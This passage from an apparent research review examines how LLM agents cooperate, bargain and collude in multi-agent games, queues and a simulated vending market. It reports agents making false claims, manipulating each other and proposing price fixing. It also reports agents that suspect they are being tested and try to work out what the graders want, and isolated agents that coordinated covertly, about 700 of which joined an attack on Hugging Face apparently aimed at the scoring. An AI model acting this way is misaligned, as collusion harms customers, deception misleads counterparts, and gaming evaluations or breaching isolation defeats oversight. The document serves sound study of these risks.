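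That conclusion fits o3 better than o3-mini. In the ordinary game, o3-mini answered 95% of requests and reached 50%. Automating the requests cut this to 17%, even though other agents were asking for everything they needed. If o3-mini were simply uncooperative, it should have done as badly in the ordinary game. The automated requests may have changed how it behaved, for example by giving it more to deal with at once.

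A bonus for each piece of information sent, worth a tenth of a task, nearly tripled o3's output. Telling agents exactly what to do, including sending information when asked, raised o3's output by 83% and doubled GPT-5-mini's. The habit of bargaining therefore seems fairly easy to change.

### One-shot dilemmas and ways out of them

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested one model, Gemini 3 Flash, both with medium reasoning and with none. They also tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B. The agents played four games in which each player gains by defecting but everyone does better if all cooperate. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, two players earn 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 3 and the other earns 0.

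In single-round games, all the recent models defected nearly every time, with or without reasoning. Only GPT-4o, the oldest model, cooperated about half the time in most of the games.

This differs from the public goods study, in which non-reasoning models cooperated. Newer models may be more selfish, but the instructions also differed. Tewolde and colleagues told agents to maximise their own points, while Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues gave them no goal. GPT-4o, which took part in both studies, contributed about two-thirds of its tokens in the repeated game with sanctions but free-rode about 80% of the time in CoopEval's one-round public goods game. A non-reasoning model can therefore look cooperative or selfish depending on the goal and the rules.

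Tewolde and colleagues then added rules that make cooperation worthwhile even for a selfish player:

- **Repetition.** The same players meet again with a probability of 0.8 after each round. In the prisoner's dilemma, the threat of permanent reversion can sustain cooperation if this probability is at least 0.5.
- **Reputation.** Players change partners every round but see the new partner's record. In one version, they also see the records of that partner's earlier partners.
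- **Mediation.** Players can let a mediator choose for them. It might cooperate if both players delegate and defect if only one does, so delegating is never worse than defecting.
- **Contracts.** Players can agree on binding payments. If a defector must pay 2 to a cooperator, defecting against a cooperator earns 3 − 2 = 1 instead of 3, and cooperating against a defector earns 2 instead of 0. Cooperation is then the best choice whatever the other player does.

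Agents proposed the mediators and contracts themselves and voted on them. The scores below are scaled so that 0 is what players earn if everyone defects and 1 is what they earn if everyone cooperates. A single model can score above 1 if it receives payments under a contract.

| Added rule | Average of all models | Gemini 3 Flash, no reasoning | Gemini 3 Flash, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
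| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| Reputation, with earlier partners' records | 0.23 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.14 | 1.06 |

Contracts and mediation restored cooperation better than repetition did. But all three mechanisms scored at least 0.99 in a simulated population where the more successful models became more common. The advantage of contracts and mediation over repetition therefore depends partly on the presence of weaker models.

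Turning reasoning on made little difference to Gemini under any of the rules, and the gaps in the table could all be due to chance. This comparison is the best available evidence on whether reasoning itself makes an agent less cooperative, but it covers only one model. The comparison with Qwen3-30B is less useful because that non-reasoning model was prompted to reason step by step before acting.

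The same rules could help a cartel. Sellers that can make binding payments to each other no longer have to rely on the threat of a price war. Tewolde and colleagues warn that cooperation between agents, such as collusion, can harm those outside the group.

### A larger reasoning budget

Reasoning can also vary by degree. In *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues varied the agents' general capability and, separately, the number of tokens they could use for reasoning. They ran over 5,000 games with more than 30 models, in which up to ten agents divided items, bargained over a treaty or decided how to spend a shared budget.

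More capable agents increased the total gains from a deal, but they also took more from weaker agents. Capability gaps disrupted the treaty game less than the other two games. A larger reasoning budget did not reliably improve an agent's bargaining.

That agrees with Andric's result for Gemini, and with the focal-point tests in which more effort didn't clearly help the GPT-oss models coordinate. It seems to conflict with the large gains in *The Price of Thought*. One possible explanation is that some reasoning helps an agent follow the rules and do the arithmetic, but further reasoning adds little. The games also differ, and Hakimov and colleagues scored the pair's joint success rather than one agent's share.

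An agent may also reason correctly but not act on its reasoning, as in the car sales that Cosentino and colleagues studied. In such cases, a larger reasoning budget may only produce more analysis that the agent does not use.

### The comparisons side by side

| Study | Design | Finding | Main confounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andric | Three models, reasoning on and off | No agreements either way without notes | Memory: agents saw only five turns. Token budget: different limits, though higher limits barely changed the results |
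| Hakimov and colleagues | Four models switched on and off, two pairs of separate versions | Higher scores for all but Llama | Token budget: reasoning cost far more. Training differed within two pairs |
| Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues | Separate models, plus three effort levels of o3-mini | Reasoning models contributed less, but o3-mini contributed more with more effort | Provider: all the reasoning models came from OpenAI |
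| Yadav and colleagues | Eight separate models | Reasoning models ranged from 17% to 79% of the possible output | Provider and model generation. No version with reasoning off |
| Tewolde and colleagues | One model both ways, four others | Recent models defected either way | Model generation: GPT-4o was the oldest and most cooperative. Qwen3-30B also reasoned when prompted |
| Zhang and colleagues | A range of reasoning budgets, over 30 models | No reliable gain from a larger budget | Provider and model generation, when comparing capability across models |

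Reasoning and non-reasoning models behave most alike in experiments that change only the reasoning setting. In the regulatory talks, neither reached agreement without notes. In one-shot dilemmas, both versions of Gemini defected, and added rules restored cooperation to about the same extent in both.

Reasoning and non-reasoning models differ most in tasks that take a lot of working out. Reasoning helped GPT-5 and Claude 4 divide items, match grids and stay within a weight limit. It also made DeepSeek's moves in the regulatory talks more varied, but that didn't lead to agreements.

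The claim that reasoning makes agents more selfish rests on comparisons between separate models, which also differ in provider and training. No experiment that switches reasoning on and off shows this effect. The evidence on price fixing has the same problem. In the eight-round market, DeepSeek-R1 received high illegality scores far more often than the non-reasoning DeepSeek-V3, but the two models also differ in training.

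Alliances have been studied even less. The regulatory talks come closest to testing them, since two or more parties could side against another, but Andric measured how the talks ended rather than who supported whom. The other comparisons with reasoning on and off mostly involve two players, too few for an alliance.

### Missing comparisons of persuasion

None of these studies directly compares how reasoning and non-reasoning models persuade other agents. The agents in the public goods game couldn't talk. Tewolde and colleagues classified the reasons behind agents' decisions, and Yadav and colleagues counted bargaining terms in private notes. Hakimov and colleagues had agents talk to each other, but they analysed the agents' private reasoning for loops, language and awareness of their role, and did not analyse the messages for tactics.

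In earlier work on tactics, the house sale included both reasoning and non-reasoning models, but no model played it with reasoning both on and off, so the differences in tactics don't isolate the effect of reasoning.

A direct test would have the same model make the same offer to the same listener with reasoning on and off, then code its messages for shared-value appeals and cost-benefit framing. Andric's logs could provide a first look because agents gave a short explanation with every move. The logs could show whether reasoning changes the arguments an agent uses, but not which arguments work, since almost every negotiation without notes failed.

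## Long simulations and deployed agents

Many negotiation experiments end before an alliance has had time to fail. A longer game lets agents build up debts and reputations. In the warehouse example, A and B might settle on a rule by June, such as taking turns to propose, and C might know which of them keeps its word. The alliance also has more time to fail, since one partner may eventually stop needing the other or lose track of what it promised.

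### Five coding agents and one computer

Kumar, Abebe and colleagues (2026), in *SCARCE*, had five agents write software on a shared computer that only one could use at a time. Each agent had to rebuild a program from its documentation and a working copy whose code it couldn't read. The agent could learn what the program did only by running it, which required time on the shared computer. In the basic version, each agent had 25 minutes and 1,000 credits per task and did up to four tasks in a row.

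Agents that want computer time negotiate in four steps:

1. Each states the place in the queue it wants, for how long (up to five minutes), and how many credits it will pay.
2. Each gives its reasons, which the others can read.
3. Any of them can send private messages to another.
4. Each votes on the order of the whole queue.

The software combines the votes and charges each agent its own bid when its turn starts. Waiting in the queue counts against an agent's 25 minutes, but negotiating doesn't. According to the prompt, the highest bidder for a place should generally get it, and agents work out for themselves how to break ties. The prompt also tells them that they may negotiate with the same agents many more times.

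### How often alliances appeared

Kumar and colleagues sorted the agents' behaviour into 21 categories, from anchoring on an early bid to letting the shortest job go first. Language models then labelled each round, and a round could have several labels. The table gives the share of rounds in the first task that showed each alliance-related behaviour.

| Behaviour | What counts | Claude Opus 5 | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.3 | GLM-5.2 |
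|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reciprocity | Giving way in return for a later favour | 19% | 13% | 18% | 21% |
| Reputation | Acting with an eye to how others will see it later | 30% | 10% | 6% | 1% |
| Coalition formation | Making an explicit arrangement for later rounds | 14% | 10% | 27% | 16% |
| Coalition loyalty | Giving up a better option to keep the arrangement | 11% | 1% | 6% | 9% |
| Exclusion | Favouring a partner over an agent with a similar claim | 2% | 3% | 0% | 6% |
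| Divide and conquer | Telling two agents different things so that they can't combine | 0% | 0% | 0% | under 1% |

Four older or smaller models showed almost none of this. Only one of them, gpt-oss-120b, traded favours, and it did so in 4% of rounds. The difference may be partly that some models rarely write to each other, which gives them few chances to make a deal. GLM-5.3 used private messages more than seven times as often as Kimi K2.6. GPT-5.6 Luna formed no alliances at either its "high" or its "max" reasoning setting.

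Exclusion rates are too low to compare models. In one set of runs, Kimi K3 agents negotiated 125 times, so a rate of 3% would be about four of those negotiations.

### A favour returned

Kumar and colleagues illustrate loyalty with a run of GLM-5.3 agents. In round 3, worker-02 let worker-05 go first, and in return worker-05 promised to support worker-02 the next time they tied.

Worker-02 and worker-05 tied again in round 4, each bidding 350 credits for first place and four minutes of computer time. Worker-04, the only other bidder, had offered 240 credits for two minutes and accepted third place. In its messages, worker-05 argued that it should go first and told worker-04 that it would list itself first in the vote. Worker-04 wrote that it would do the same, which would have given worker-05 two of the three votes. But in its private reasoning, worker-05 put worker-02 first and wrote that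 it was honouring the earlier deal "in full".

Going second meant waiting up to four of the 25 minutes, so loyalty had a real downside. However, worker-05's messages contradict its private reasoning, so the episode counts as loyalty only if its final vote matched that reasoning.

The deal didn't hurt worker-04, which had bid the least and would have come third in either order. Kumar and colleagues compare such turn-taking to bid rotation, in which firms take turns winning contracts. Bid rotation harms the buyer because the firms stop competing on price, but these two agents both still bid 350. Their arrangement would have become collusion if they had used it to make an agent with an equal claim wait. The exclusion category covers such cases, which were much rarer than coalition formation.

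### Precedents and disputes

Some groups also developed rules that applied to everyone. In another GLM-5.3 run, an agent that had bid 1,000 credits was due to go first for five minutes. A lower bidder had less than 400 seconds left and needed 120 of them, so it would have run out of time if it had waited. Two other agents asked the top bidder to let the lower bidder go first. They cited a precedent from round 12, when the group had agreed to the same exception, and added that the top bidder would lose only two minutes, which it could easily spare. Their messages combined a shared-value appeal (the precedent) with cost-benefit framing (the two minutes).

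Agents can also argue over a rule once it stops suiting one of them. A group of Kimi K3 agents had a rule that when bids tied, the shorter job went first. Worker-02 had won a place from worker-05 under this rule in round 19. In round 31 the rule favoured worker-05, and worker-02 argued that the agent with less time left should go first instead. Worker-05 replied, "A convention that only binds when it favors you isn't a convention." Two other agents also applied the rule in worker-05's favour.

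### Why the alliances faded

GLM-5.3 agents formed no alliances when their memory lasted only one round. This is partly true by definition, since an agent can't honour a deal it has forgotten, but the agents also stopped proposing new deals, as the theory of alliances would predict. The alliances in the table formed during the first task, so memory between rounds was enough, although Kumar and colleagues write in their introduction that alliances need memory across tasks.

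In later tasks, the alliances tended to give way to bidding wars. The median winning bid among GLM-5.3 agents rose from 350 credits in the first quarter of a run to 625 in the last. But in a separate comparison, GLM-5.3's average bid fell from the first task to the last when all agents had equal budgets, and rose when one agent had more credits than the rest.

Kumar and colleagues suspect that their own design caused some of this decline. After each task, each agent wrote a report that encouraged it to drop any strategy that hadn't completed the task. No agent completed its first task, so every strategy looked like a failure. In a GLM-5.2 run, one agent reminded another that, according to both their reports, "rotation deals and late positions destroyed our deadlines". Easier tasks would show whether alliances last longer when they seem to work. Kumar and colleagues also haven't established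 whether the alliances helped or hurt the whole group.

### A simulated year of vending machines

Agents that compete for customers have a more direct reason to collude. Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, analysed 20 runs of Vending-Bench Arena, a simulated market from Andon Labs. Each run covers up to a year. Typically, four agents each start with $500 and run separate vending-machine businesses at the same location. They buy stock, set prices, see each other's prices, and can send each other private emails, money or goods. Their instructions were to run a profitable business and didn't mention deception or collusion.

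Claude Sonnet 4.6 classified the 2,583 emails the agents sent each other, and software checked factual claims against the simulation's records. Li and colleagues call an email misaligned if it contains a false factual claim, manipulation, a threat, or explicit or tacit collusion. Sharing an order to meet a supplier's minimum doesn't count.

They classified 325 emails (12.6%) as misaligned, and every run had some. About 65% of these contained false claims and about 21% involved collusion, so roughly one in 40 of all emails was collusive. In one collusive email, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote to Gemini 3 Pro as a "fellow" vending operator and proposed charging $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water. It argued that low prices were reducing everyone's profits, claimed that two other operators were already discussing the idea, and offered to share supplier contacts.

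The email is a clear attempt at price fixing. But the count includes proposals that nobody accepted, so it doesn't show how many cartels formed or whether customers paid more.

Many of the false claims may have been mistakes. Li and colleagues checked summaries of the agents' reasoning for 131 emails with false claims and found none that confirmed an intention to mislead. For the other kinds of misaligned email, the summaries confirmed intent in 33 of 87 cases. The false claims were mostly about past payments and deliveries. In 73% of the false payment claims, the agent had looked up payments in its bank records within the previous day and still got the facts wrong.

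Agents were also more likely to keep promises made in misaligned emails. They carried out 57% of the transfers of money or goods promised in these emails, compared with 32% in neutral ones. The 57% figure comes from only 58 promises, but all four models with enough data showed the same pattern. An agent may try harder to keep a promise when it expects something valuable in return, such as a price agreement.

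### How misconduct spread between sellers

An agent's odds of sending a misaligned email were 1.65 times as high (95% confidence interval 1.25 to 2.18) if at least one of the last five emails from the same partner had been misaligned. If an email would otherwise have a 12% chance of being misaligned, this corresponds to a chance of about 18%. The association was weaker when Li and colleagues compared each agent only with itself, with odds 1.42 times as high.

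This doesn't prove that one agent's misconduct causes another's. Two sellers who negotiate a price agreement over several emails will each send and receive collusive messages, so a single deal can produce this pattern. Li and colleagues point out that agents could have refused, and a refusal would have counted as pro-competitive. An experiment could settle the question by replacing one collusive email with a harmless one and continuing the simulation from there.

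The odds of a misaligned email fell by about 10% every 30 days, although Li and colleagues had expected misconduct to increase towards the end of the year, when agents have less future business to lose. At that rate, the odds would fall to about a quarter of their starting level over a year. Agents may have tested each other early on and then settled into a routine. Bankruptcies can't fully explain the decline, because it also appeared within individual agents.

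The share of misaligned emails ranged from 3.5% to 38.1% across 13 models. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which also judged the emails, had the highest rate. Misaligned emails from Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were mostly proposals for explicit collusion, while false claims were more common overall. Some models sent few emails (as few as 21), so the ranking is unreliable. Rates varied far more among models from the same company than among company averages. Models that earned more when running a business alone were no more or less likely to misbehave, though this comparison covers only 12 models.

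The overall rate was fairly similar when two other models repeated the classification, at 11.5% and 10.4%. All three models may have missed many cases. In a sample of 50 emails that one researcher labelled by hand, each found only 57% of those the researcher considered misaligned.

### Hundreds of anonymous agents

Agents in very large groups may never learn who they are dealing with, unlike a seller in a market of four, which can get to know its rivals. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied such large groups in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, using three small models. They told each model to be either cooperative or selfish, then had it describe a strategy for a game and turn that strategy into a program. The programs played 20 rounds and received only the number of players who had cooperated in earlier rounds.

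The first game is a public goods game like the earlier ones, except that each player has one token and the software doubles the pool. The second game gives everyone a bonus if at least half the players contribute. In the third, players harvest a shared stock that grows back unless they take too much.

Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users who tended to copy the model and instruction of users who earned more. The table shows the average results towards the end of 2,000 generations. Welfare runs from 0%, the lowest total the players could earn, to 100%, the highest.

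| Game | Group size | Users with the cooperative instruction | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 4 | 40% | 65% |
| Bonus for enough contributions | 4 | 18% | 57% |
| Shared stock | 4 | 56% | 91% |
| Public goods | 64 | 11% | 4% |
| Bonus for enough contributions | 64 | 9% | 23% |
| Shared stock | 64 | 19% | 15% |

Selfish strategies prevailed in all three games in groups of 64. In groups of four, cooperative strategies made up a small majority in one game and a large minority in another. Willis and colleagues suggest that small groups sometimes consist entirely of cooperators, who then earn enough that others copy them.

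The rules also make selfishness more tempting in a larger group, at least in the public goods game. A contributor gets back 2/4 = 0.5 of its token in a group of four, but only 2/64, or about 0.03, in a group of 64. So the experiment can't separate the effect of more players from that of a worse return. Increasing the multiplier in proportion to group size would keep the return the same.

The effect of an instruction to be selfish also varied by model. In the public goods game, groups made up only of Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's selfish strategies still achieved good welfare, while groups of GPT-5.4 Mini's selfish strategies came close to the worst possible result.

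These programs couldn't form alliances because they couldn't recognise or talk to each other. In *SCARCE*, agents that remembered their partners did form alliances. Memory of particular partners may be essential, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to prove it. Willis and colleagues suggest adding reputations or communication to large groups, though these, like binding contracts, could also help a cartel.

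### Evidence from outside simulations

Outside experiments, language-model agents are starting to interact across organisations, and some already deal with unknown parties on the open internet, according to Reid and colleagues.

Field evidence on pricing software comes from older algorithms. At German petrol stations that used them, margins rose in duopolies, where two stations compete. Those algorithms couldn't propose a deal in words, so the finding is at most evidence of tacit coordination. It is a reason to take the simulated price rises seriously, but it can't show how language-model agents would behave.

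One real case of unplanned coordination occurred during a test in July 2026, when about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other turned a shared store of software packages into a message board. Kumar and colleagues recount that the agents invented conventions such as HOLD and VETO to manage shared files and pressed each other to keep earlier commitments. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR concluded that the attack seemed mainly aimed at learning how the test was scored. The agents' coordination harmed an outsider, but they weren't trading or bargaining over a deal.

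Software can also harm outsiders without any coordination. Willis and colleagues mention that programs collecting training data for language models sent so many requests that they took down some small code-hosting websites.

None of these cases documents language-model agents fixing prices or forming an alliance while trading for real users. The simulated emails and queues can't provide that evidence, because no real customer or firm had anything to lose.

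### The price of realism

Long simulations produce a lot of text from few independent runs. The 2,583 vending emails come from 20 runs, and the agents in each run influenced one another, so a single persistent cartel could have produced many of the collusive emails. Li and colleagues allow for this when they estimate the overall rate, so its confidence interval is wide (8.9% to 16.6%).

Many conditions also change at once in a long simulation. Agents with little stock were more likely to send misaligned emails, but they may also have been short of time, dependent on a rival for supplies, or confused about past orders. In a short pricing game, an experimenter can change one sentence of the prompt and keep everything else the same.

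Researchers pick out the most memorable episodes after the fact. Li and colleagues note that an earlier working paper drew striking examples from the same vending-machine simulations without measuring how often such episodes occurred. Kumar and colleagues derived their categories from the agents' logs, so new runs would better test how well those categories fit.

Agents also don't always treat a realistic task as real. Some GLM-5.3 agents with no time left in *SCARCE* wrote that the situation was probably a test and tried to work out what the graders were looking for.

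Researchers could recover some experimental control by rewinding a saved run and changing one thing, as Fish and colleagues did with their pricing games. For example, they could return to round 4 of the GLM-5.3 run and delete worker-05's promise from its memory. If, over many replays, worker-05 supported worker-02 as often without the promise as with it, the promise wouldn't explain its choice.
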